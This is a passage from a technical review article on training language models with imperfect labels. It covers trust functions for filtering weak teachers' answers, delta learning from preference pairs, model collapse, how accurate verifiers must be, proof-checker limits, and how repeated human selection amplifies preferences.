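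The OLMo models are a better test. The trust function raised the 13-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 1.3 points for labels chosen by the teacher's own confidence and 0.9 points for random weak labels.

The general-knowledge results may still overstate this trust function's accuracy, because its training data may well have included many of the target questions and their answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, but MMLU proper has only about 16,000. The rest are probably its auxiliary training questions, which MMLU's makers collected from older tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Three of the five target datasets come from those same tests. With the Qwen teacher, the trust function ranked a right answer above a wrong one at least 99.7 per cent of the time on those three, compared with 85 and 76 per cent on the other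 two.

The mathematics experiments don't have this problem. To prepare students for AIME, the American school contest, the team trained a trust function on MATH, a set of easier contest problems, and used it to filter the teacher's answers to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The students then practised on the selected problems by reinforcement learning, with the teacher's answers as the answer key. Nearly a third of those answers were wrong, but the students still improved about 92 per cent as much as they would have with true labels.

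Qwen models are known to improve at mathematics even with meaningless rewards, so the team repeated the test with a Llama student. Random weak labels lowered this student's accuracy from 45.8 to 43.0 per cent. Filtered labels raised it to 51.1 per cent, close to the 51.7 per cent from true labels. I find this result the most convincing because the student gained from weak labels only after the trust function filtered them.

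### How filtered labels can beat true ones

In chess, the Qwen student did better with filtered weak labels (44.1 per cent) than with true ones (39.9). The labels are moves in puzzles from the website Lichess, and each student trained on 50,000 of them. Untrained students scored zero, partly because they often failed to write a valid move, so some of the improvement in every column comes from learning the answer format.

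However, the students with true labels trained on random puzzles, while the others trained on puzzles the trust function had picked. To separate the effect of the puzzles from that of the labels, the team kept the picked puzzles and replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, which changed 4.7 per cent of the labels. The student then scored 43.6 per cent, so 3.7 points of the 4.2-point advantage came from the choice of puzzles and only half a point from the teacher's moves.

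That half point is interesting because all four students in this test did slightly worse with the official moves. When the chess engine Stockfish compared the moves where the teacher and the key disagreed, it often rated the teacher's move higher, and about two thirds of these moves led to checkmate. The trust function kept them even though it had learned from a key that marked such moves wrong. This is a small example of a selector finding good data that its makers' standard would have rejected.

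The OLMo student scored 41.5 per cent, far below the 54.5 per cent it reached with true labels, even though its teacher was four times as accurate as the Qwen student's teacher. The two trust functions were about equally good at identifying right answers. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how close its student will come to the score from true labels, and the paper does not really explain the difference.

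The team also built a chain in which each trained student became the teacher of the next larger one. The final 14-billion-parameter student scored 48.2 per cent, compared with 44.1 when the smallest model taught it directly and 39.1 for a chain without filtering. Burns and colleagues had also found that small steps in model size helped in chess, but they saw little benefit on language tasks and none on chatbot preferences. A filtered chain needs labelled puzzles to train the trust functions, so it can't rely on weak labels alone.

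### What a trust function needs

A trust function needs correct labels to train on. In chess, one trained on 100 labelled puzzles ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for 1,000 puzzles and 96 per cent for 50,000. The labelled problems can be easier than the target problems, as in the mathematics experiments, but they have to share the answer format. A trust function trained on chess ranked answers to multiple-choice questions correctly only 56 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Curators therefore can't train one trust function in a field where correct labels are easy to get and use it everywhere else.

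They also have to decide how many labels to keep. In the general-knowledge experiments, the team set this number by counting how many target questions the teacher had answered correctly, which curators wouldn't know in practice. As an alternative, they suggest labelling a small sample of the target problems. If n of the sampled answers score above a cut-off and a share r̂ of those are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above that cut-off is at most

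r̂ + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

With n = 474 and δ = 0.1, the square root is about 0.05, so curators who will accept 10 per cent wrong labels must find no more than 5 per cent in the sample. On chess, this rule kept 16 per cent of the pool, whose real error rate was below 10 per cent. But the formula holds only for a single cut-off chosen in advance. The team tried thousands of cut-offs, and after correcting for that, the best guarantee they could get was an error rate of at most about 15 per cent.

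### Using the student's knowledge, or the teacher's confidence

Curators can also predict whether the student already knows the answer, rather than whether the teacher is right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to do this, again using a related dataset with correct answers. If the classifier estimates at least an 80 per cent chance that the student knows the answer, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise the student trains on the weak label, which the method first adjusts towards the labels of similar questions.

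With GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, the method reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on science questions, compared with 77.9 per cent for plain weak labels. It recovered 65 per cent of the gap there, but only 35 per cent on a test of common-sense reading and 15 per cent on yes-or-no reading questions. On the yes-or-no questions, the blended target that had worked well for Burns and colleagues left the student less accurate than its teacher. Reinforcing a student's own predictions can evidently reduce its accuracy when those predictions are unreliable.

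For preference data, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, keep every weak label but give the confident ones more weight. A small model learns from some human comparisons to give each answer a score. It then labels the remaining pairs, and each pair gets the weight

C = 2(σ(s₁ − s₂) − 0.5)

where s₁ is the higher score, s₂ the lower one and σ the Bradley–Terry curve that QuRating also uses. Two answers with equal scores get no weight. A lead of one point gives a weight of 0.46, and a lead of three points gives 0.91.

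The small models, with 125 million and 500 million parameters, learned from 30 per cent of the human comparisons and matched people's choices on the rest only about 65 per cent of the time. Yet students trained on their weighted labels did better in seven of eight tests than students trained on all the human comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 70.6 per cent with the weighted labels and 65.1 per cent with the human comparisons. Weighting also worked better than keeping only the most confident 30 per cent of pairs.

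Human comparisons are noisy, and a small model fitted to many of them may average out some of the noise. But Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model preferred the student's answer to one from before preference tuning. They ran each experiment once, and no person judged the answers. If the small model and the reward model both favour the same obvious features of a good answer, the score will overstate how much people would prefer the student's answers.

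### Training on problems that are easy enough to grade

Curators can also avoid wrong labels by training only on problems they can mark, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Two papers from 2024 made this look promising. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models fine-tuned on hard questions. Hard questions also cost more to label and have more wrong labels, so easy ones can be the better choice even for a curator who cares only about hard problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a grader on solutions to the easier levels of MATH, then used it to score attempts at the hardest levels.

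Burns and colleagues had already found a less encouraging result in chess. They fine-tuned models on correct moves for easy puzzles, using difficulty cut-offs between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

The difference may come from what makes a problem hard. A hard science question often depends on a fact that was in the model's pretraining data, so training on a few easy questions can be enough to teach it how to answer. A hard chess puzzle requires looking further ahead, which easy puzzles don't teach.

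Trust functions also select mostly easy problems, although nobody designed them to. In the mathematics experiment with the smallest teacher, the easiest level made up 12 per cent of the pool but 57 per cent of the selected problems, while the hardest level made up 32 per cent of the pool but 3 per cent of the selection. A weak teacher is mostly right about easy problems, so a good filter will mostly keep those. The students' gains on AIME are therefore also evidence that training on easier problems can help with harder ones.

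But easy problems don't help every student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random weakly labelled chess puzzles with the same mix of difficulties as the trust function's selection. Training on these instead of ordinary random puzzles raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 22.1 to 24.8 per cent but lowered a 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1 to 35.9 per cent. These scores average over puzzles of all difficulties, so they don't show whether either student got better at the hardest ones.

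### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Preference tuning needs only a comparison between two answers, because each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that this can improve a model even when it can already write better answers than both. On their account, the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, the delta, which gives it a direction in which to improve.

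They first tested this with a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, far beyond anything in the training data, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The comparisons had taught it that more headings were better, but not how many to write. Training with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed the original average.

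For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The original recipe collects answers from several strong models and has GPT-4o judge them, which costs about $10,000. They instead used answers from two small models of the same family and always chose the larger model's answer, without judging either. This rule agreed with GPT-4o 80.5 per cent of the time.

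| Preference data | Score of the model writing the chosen answers | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. The best small pair performed as well as the original data, and even a model that scored 11 points below the student could supply useful chosen answers.

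Some of these teachers were weaker than the student only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 per cent on the MATH test, about twice the student's 31.2, so the student's improvement in mathematics isn't a case of learning from weaker answers. The Llama pair is more convincing, because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 per cent on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, slightly below the student's 76.0, and the student's score rose to 81.5 after training.

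The team then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Larger quality gaps between the chosen and rejected answers gave better students, but gaps beyond about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale brought no further gain. Two pairings made the student worse than before, both with chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that these rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so training discouraged good behaviour. A correct comparison can therefore still be bad training data if both answers are well above the student's level.

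### The geometry of a useful comparison

Geng and colleagues also prove that comparisons can help in a simple classifier. They use the same geometry as Dohmatob and colleagues, in which a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Training a student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it, on average, along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, with each scaled to length one. Since the stronger teacher's direction is closer to the true one, this difference always points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are poor.

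It also contains the teachers' errors. Write α for the cosine of a model's angle to the truth and e for its error, the part of its direction at right angles to the truth. The student, with subscript 0, begins to improve if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how much the comparison reinforces the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the right side is close to zero. If the student is 80 per cent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, then in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90 per cent of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student.

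Unlike random draws, most real models learn from much the same web pages, so they are likely to share mistakes. In the example, the left side is about 0.096. If the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the right side is about 0.385 times the cosine between the stronger teacher's errors and the student's. Once that cosine exceeds 0.25, the comparison makes the student worse, even though the stronger teacher is still better than the weaker one. Most curators would see nothing wrong with the data.

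The formula also suggests how to choose the pairs. Only the difference between the teachers matters, so an error that both make to the same degree cancels out. If the weaker teacher makes the student's mistakes and the stronger one doesn't, the right side becomes negative and the comparison helps even more. Curators would therefore benefit from pairs in which the rejected answer contains the student's typical errors. But a fault that is more common in the stronger teacher's answers won't cancel, and the bold headings show how much a student can exaggerate such a feature.

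### When the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern

All these methods work best when weak judges make mistakes at random, or on cases that someone can recognise. Let e(x) be the chance that a teacher mislabels a problem of kind x, with two possible labels. A student that can tell the kinds apart and sees plenty of examples will learn the more common label for each kind. It will be right wherever e(x) is below one half and wrong wherever it is above. Three teachers with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students:

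| Teacher's mistakes | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the problems of every kind | 80% | 100% |
| Every problem of one kind, which makes up 20% of the total | 80% | 80% |
| 60% of the problems of one kind, which makes up a third of the total | 80% | 67% |

A student trained on a teacher's labels learns the teacher's consistent mistakes, while random ones average out. The last student is less accurate than its teacher because it always makes a mistake that its teacher makes only often.

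Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments on science questions. When the teacher had a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce every mistake and barely improved on the teacher. They then flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the first teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

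They also made imitation as easy as possible by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." Average recovery fell from about 20 per cent to almost zero. With the blended target, it fell from about 80 per cent to 5 per cent.

In ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. Counting on this with human teachers would be risky. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger model to reproduce because they are unlike anything in its pretraining data, whereas human mistakes are common on the web. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people would say, including when people are wrong.

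Even in their experiments, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data, as they began to fit the teacher's errors. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which the curators lack.

A trust function can catch a teacher's systematic mistake, even a confident one, if its labelled data contain the same mistake and mark it as wrong. It can't if the people who wrote the labels share the misconception, because it then learns that the teacher is right whenever the teacher agrees with them.

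Restricting training to easy problems keeps out mistakes that people make only on hard ones. But it can't prevent a model from learning a simple rule that works on every easy problem and fails on hard ones, because no easy problem contradicts the rule. A few expensive, carefully checked labels on hard problems could expose such a rule, and would probably help the curators more than many more labels on easy problems.

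## Self-generated data and the checkers that filter it

A model can also write its own training data. Curators supply the problems, and a loop does the rest:

1. The model writes many answers to each problem.
2. A checker (the verifier) accepts some of them and rejects the others.
3. The curators train the model, or a new one, on the accepted answers.
4. The trained model starts again at step 1.

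The loop can only work if the model sometimes writes better answers than it usually does. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much better, using a small model trained on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of a matrix. These are five numbers that software can compute exactly, and an answer counted as right if it was within 1 per cent. When the model wrote 50 candidate answers for each matrix, the best of them was right 60.4 per cent of the time, but the one the model rated most probable was right only 19.2 per cent of the time. The model's own ratings therefore often failed to identify a right answer among its candidates.

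At a looser tolerance of 2 per cent, a new model trained on a million of the best candidates was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent for the model that had generated them. But fine-tuning a stronger model on the same data lowered its accuracy from 93 to 87 per cent, so data that is better than its generator's usual output can still make a stronger model worse.

### Training without a checker

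Early research on self-generated data mostly left out the filtering step, with bad results. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and drifts away from the original data. In early collapse, models lose rare kinds of text. In late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

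Rare text can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one text in 1,000 is about an obscure subject, and each model learns from 1,000 texts written by its predecessor. The chance that none of those texts covers the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, later models can't recover the subject.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

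Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained successive small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, loss on real test stories rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, loss stayed level or fell. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but contained only the latest model's stories. Image models slowly got worse even when data accumulated, and their pictures lost details such as glasses.

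A simple case shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the task is to estimate an average, and each batch of data adds a random error with variance 1:

- If each batch replaces the last, every new estimate equals the old one plus a fresh error. After t rounds the variance is t.
- If batches accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data. Its error counts for 1/t and adds 1/t² to the variance. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

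After ten rounds, the variance of the estimated average is 10 with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation. The first batch, which is the only real data, would have given a variance of 1 by itself. Accumulation limits the increase in variance, but the synthetic data adds no information about the true average.

In practice, real and synthetic text arrive mixed. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study this case, assuming that nobody can tell the two apart. If at most half of each new batch is synthetic, the variance of the estimated average keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/t. Above half, it falls more slowly. In a simple classification task, ordinary training can then stop improving, although they construct other learning algorithms that still find the right answer.

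Researchers still disagree about how serious a danger model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Position* (2025) finds conflicting definitions across papers, and sometimes within the same paper. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and say that researchers generally consider it irreversible. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast without those assumptions. The effect also depends on the kind of synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), one round of large-scale training on a mixture of natural text and rephrased web text did no harm, while synthetic textbooks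 produced some of the patterns of collapse. On this evidence, synthetic text isn't harmful in itself, and the main dangers are discarding real data and training on unselected output.

### How good a checker has to be

Feng and colleagues worked out how many mistakes a checker can make before the loop fails. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong. The checker keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. Out of N answers, it therefore keeps (1 − p)φN right ones and pψN wrong ones. The right answers outnumber the wrong ones if

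(1 − p)φ > pψ, which means p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The value on the right is the breakdown point. If a checker keeps 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, the breakdown point is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67 per cent. For example, if 200 of 300 answers are wrong, the checker keeps 80 of the 100 right answers and 80 of the 200 wrong ones, so half of the answers it keeps are wrong. The breakdown point is 50 per cent with no checker and 100 per cent with a perfect one.

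Feng and colleagues prove that the student becomes perfectly accurate when the generator's error rate is below the breakdown point and gets everything wrong when it is above. The switch is this sudden only with two possible labels and unlimited data. With two labels, all the wrong answers to a question are the same, and the student learns the majority label, as it does from a weak teacher.

The change is less abrupt in real training. In simulations with limited data and a mediocre checker, training on about 10,000 accepted examples gave better results than training on more. In the eigenvalue task, the team built checkers that accepted every right answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. With no checking, even 10 million answers produced a model worse than the generator, while a perfect checker nearly doubled its accuracy. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about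 65 per cent, where the checker still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The generator was wrong about 80 per cent of the time, so the two-label formula would have required a much stricter checker. But beating the generator is easier than reaching perfect accuracy. Wrong eigenvalues also differ from one another, which probably makes them less likely to outweigh the right ones.

Mistakes that the generator and checker share lower the breakdown point. A checker that keeps 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones can handle a generator that is wrong 60 per cent of the time. But if the checker shares half of the generator's misconceptions and accepts those wrong answers as readily as right ones, it keeps 60 per cent of wrong answers overall. The breakdown point then drops to 57 per cent, and training fails. Curators could predict this only if they had a sample of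 answers whose correctness they knew, because they can't measure φ and ψ without one.

The same formula is discouraging about very hard problems. Rearranged, it requires

ψ/φ < (1 − p)/p

If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the checker has to accept right answers at least 999 times as readily as wrong ones for at least half the answers it keeps to be right. From 100,000 attempts, a checker that accepts every right answer and only 1 per cent of wrong ones would keep 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. Generating more answers doesn't help, because both numbers grow in proportion. So the harder a problem is for the model, the closer to perfect the checker must be.

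### A stronger model can be a worse checker

Feng and colleagues also tested selection on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. They selected some of its summaries and trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 on them. They scored the results by how many words they shared with the professional summaries.

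Selecting by that score directly worked best. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries beat training on all the professional ones. Another method was to select the summaries that were most predictable to a language model. When Llama 2 was used for this, the new model did better than the generator. Using Llama 3, which is newer and wrote better summaries itself, worked about as well as random selection.

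Feng and colleagues' explanation is that Llama 3's scores were less correlated with Llama 2's text, and that Llama 2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. This doesn't show that checkers should resemble the generator, because the selectors measured how predictable a summary was and not whether it was accurate. Llama 2's selection also changed which articles the new model trained on, and most of those articles were new to the generator. In the eigenvalue task, where the model could only choose among its own answers to the same problem, self-selection brought no improvement. Curators can conclude from the experiment that a model's own test score is a poor guide to how well it will select another model's work.

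### A labeller who is usually wrong

Some problems are so hard that the model never writes a right answer, which leaves a checker with nothing to accept. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, add an outside labeller, who can be a person or another model. The labeller needs to be right on only a fraction β of the problems it receives and doesn't have to know which ones. Each round works as follows:

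1. The current model writes k answers to every problem, and a quality check marks each one as right or wrong.
2. If any answer to a problem is right, a right one goes into the training data.
3. The labeller answers all the remaining problems. These answers go into the training data unchecked, with a small total weight α.
4. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

To bring the final model's error rate below ε, it is enough to run T rounds, where

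T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

With β, α and ε all equal to 0.1, the three terms are about 30, 20 and 1, so 51 rounds are enough. In every round, the model also has to write at least (2 ln T + ln n)/β answers to each of n problems. For 10,000 problems, that is about 171 answers per problem. The guarantee then holds with at least 98 per cent probability.

The method resembles boosting, which builds an accurate classifier by repeatedly focusing a weak one on the cases it still gets wrong. In each round, the labeller correctly answers at least a tenth of its problems. The model learns those answers along with many wrong ones. When it later writes 171 answers to a problem, at least one is very likely to be right. The quality check finds a right answer and adds it to the data, where it soon outweighs the wrong labels.

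The result depends mostly on the quality check, which the theorem assumes never makes a mistake. If curators could also apply the check to the labeller's answers, they wouldn't need the loop, because they could keep sending back the unsolved problems. After 22 rounds, fewer than a tenth would remain unsolved. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in practice the labeller's success rate would collapse once only hard problems remained. A person who can revise the improving model's latest attempts might keep that rate up. If nobody can solve any of the remaining problems even with such help, β is zero and the theorem no longer applies.

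The theorem also assumes that the model learns its training data perfectly, however little weight an example has. With α at 0.1, all the labeller's answers in a round together have a tenth of the weight of one checked answer, and no real training process would reliably learn from examples with so little weight.

The team tried a version of the algorithm on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, training it on its own answers for five rounds. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

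| Training data | School mathematics | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own answers, checked | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Checked answers plus labels for unsolved problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Checked answers plus labels for random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

In mathematics, the model learned as much from its own checked answers as from human-written solutions, and the labeller added several more points. Sending the labeller the unsolved problems worked slightly better than sending it random ones. In programming, none of the checked methods was clearly best, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems. The labeller was also more reliable than the theorem requires, because it was a copy of the original model that returned only right answers for any problem where it had found one.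 When the team made half of the labeller's answers wrong, accuracy in mathematics was still 43.8 per cent.

### Biased checkers and strict ones

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study many rounds of training with an imperfect checker. In their model, the checker has an estimate of the truth and accepts data that roughly agree with it. They prove that repeated training can make the generator converge to the checker's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. A stricter checker speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the end point.

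Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the checker believes it is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the checker's belief. A model that starts at 9.5 moves to 10.25, then 10.63, then 10.81. Its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, then climbs towards 1. Curators who stopped after one round would conclude that the checker worked. (The same pull acts on preferences when people keep choosing the answers they like.)

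The team also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and filtered its output for 40 rounds, using checkers that had learned to tell real digits from generated ones. With the best checker, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure where lower scores mean more realistic images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. But that checker had also trained on all 60,000, so the filtering was passing on what the checker had learned from them. Checkers trained on fewer real digits brought smaller gains, and with some of them the generator got worse.

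Even a perfect checker can select poor training data. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a checker that measures every answer's error exactly and accepts those within a set tolerance. They find that some randomness in the generator's answers can improve the trained model. Suppose a model's answers to a question centre on 13, the truth is 10, and the checker accepts anything from 9 to 11. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the checker accepts practically none of the answers. With a standard deviation of 3, it accepts about 16 per cent, and these can correct the model. With a standard deviation of 30, it accepts under 3 per cent. When the answers vary too little, the checker mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, so the model has little to learn from them.

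A stricter tolerance can also increase the error. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, the error first fell and then rose as the checker became stricter. The checker accepted fewer examples, and the errors in the fixed parameters remained. This analysis covers linear regression, so it is weak evidence about the best tolerance for a language model. But it does show that the accuracy of the accepted answers is not enough to evaluate a checker.

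### How far each kind of checker reaches

Of these checkers, proof checkers can filter data furthest beyond the curators' own ability to judge. In a language such as Lean, an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program tests whether every step follows from fixed rules. A wrong proof can pass only if the checker has a bug, so ψ is almost zero and the loop can work even on theorems that the model proves once in a million attempts. AI models now write machine-checked proofs of research-level results, which makes this a practical way to collect training data that the curators couldn't have graded. The method works only for subjects that people can express in formal rules.

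Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Curators can use these tests to check programs that are too intricate for them to understand, but a pass covers only the inputs tested. A bug that affects one input in 100 has an 82 per cent chance of escaping 20 random tests. A model that writes many programs for each task will eventually produce an incorrect one that passes by luck, and training then reinforces it.

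Checking only the final answer works for mathematics and science problems that someone has already solved, though the model's solution may be better than theirs. Because the reasoning isn't checked, a false argument that ends in the right answer enters the training data. A model that guesses eight times on a question with four options has a 90 per cent chance of being right at least once. Answers that are hard to guess, like the numbers in the physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected, largely prevent lucky guesses.

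Majority voting needs no answer key. The model answers a question many times, and the curators keep the most common answer. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the right answer wins the vote. If it is right 30 per cent of the time but makes one particular mistake 45 per cent of the time, the mistake wins, and more votes make that more certain. Voting also discards answers the model rarely gives, including the good ones that the loop is supposed to find.

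Model judges can assess almost anything, including essays and advice, but their error rates are the hardest to know. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, had 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters review each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. The reviewer saw the full answer, was told it might be wrong, and wrote the final version.

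Comparing reviewed answers only with the first model's original answers overstates the benefit of review. When Qwen3 8B reviewed Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3 8B working alone would have scored another 6.4 points higher. Across 96 combinations of author and reviewer, the result beat the stronger of the two models in only nine. When the weaker model was the reviewer, as happens when curators' generator has become more capable than their checker, review made the answers significantly worse in 22 of 48 combinations.

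The main reason was that reviewers tended to follow the answer they were reviewing. One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen got 11 when it worked alone, but as a reviewer it copied Llama's list and answered 10. On questions that the reviewer could solve alone but the other model could not, the final answer was right 40 per cent of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17 per cent when it was the weaker one.

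The reviewers in this study rewrote answers, whereas a checker in the loop only accepts or rejects them. Still, a model that adopts a wrong answer after reading it would probably have accepted that answer as a checker. The study covers fairly small models, mostly without extended reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

Zhang and Shrestha had a stronger and a weaker model answer independently, then trained a small classifier to choose between the answers using features such as their length and the models' confidence. This was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one's answer, and it used less computation. It was also 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. A separate AI judge that compared the two answers gained 4.1 points over the stronger model, more than half the gain possible from choosing perfectly between them. Curators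 who use a model as a checker should therefore have it solve the problem in a separate step, before it sees the answer. Telling a reviewer to commit to its own answer first didn't help when it could already see the other one.

### What a proof checker leaves unjudged

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what its author meant.

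The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it as the statement that for every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2. This statement allows p and q to be equal, which is easy to miss. Any prime above N can then serve as both, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A checker would correctly accept a proof a few lines long, and a curator who trusted the label "twin prime conjecture" would file it as a proof of an open problem.

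The loop makes such errors more common among the accepted proofs, because a faulty statement is often much easier to prove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are faulty and easy to prove, and the model proves 45 of them but only 19 of the 950 faithful ones. About 70 per cent of the accepted proofs are then proofs of the wrong statement, although only 5 per cent of the statements were faulty and the checker made no mistakes. These proofs are still valid, so a model can learn correct deduction from them, but if the training data pairs them with the English statements, the model also learns false translations. To prevent this, someone who understands the subject has to compare the formal and English statements, which is far less work than following the proofs.

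Proof checkers also don't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. Software can generate endless true statements, such as 1,234 + 8,766 = 10,000, and a checker will accept them all. Curators can partly solve this by measuring which proofs help a model solve a target set of problems, but a new concept whose uses nobody has discovered yet may not help with any of them.

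## What repeated selection does to preferences

Essays, advice and pictures can't be checked the way a proof can, so curators often keep the outputs that people like. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects these enlarged pictures. A model trained on them also learns the users' taste, even though the users weren't trying to train anything. If people then pick from that model's pictures, the next model trained on their picks learns the same taste more strongly.

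### How small preferences add up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out how fast this happens. Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the model produces output x in round t, and let the reward r(x) measure how much people like x. Each round has three steps:

1. The model produces K outputs.
2. A person picks one. The chance of picking x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K outputs.
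3. The next model trains only on the picks and reproduces their distribution exactly.

The new probability of x is therefore

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × E[K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + Σ e^r(xᵢ))]

where the sum covers the other K − 1 outputs. When K is large, this sum is close to K times the average of e^r over everything the model produces. K then cancels, leaving

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

Each round multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling is the same for every output, so it drops out of any ratio. After t rounds,

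pₜ(A)/pₜ(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × e^(t(r(A) − r(B)))

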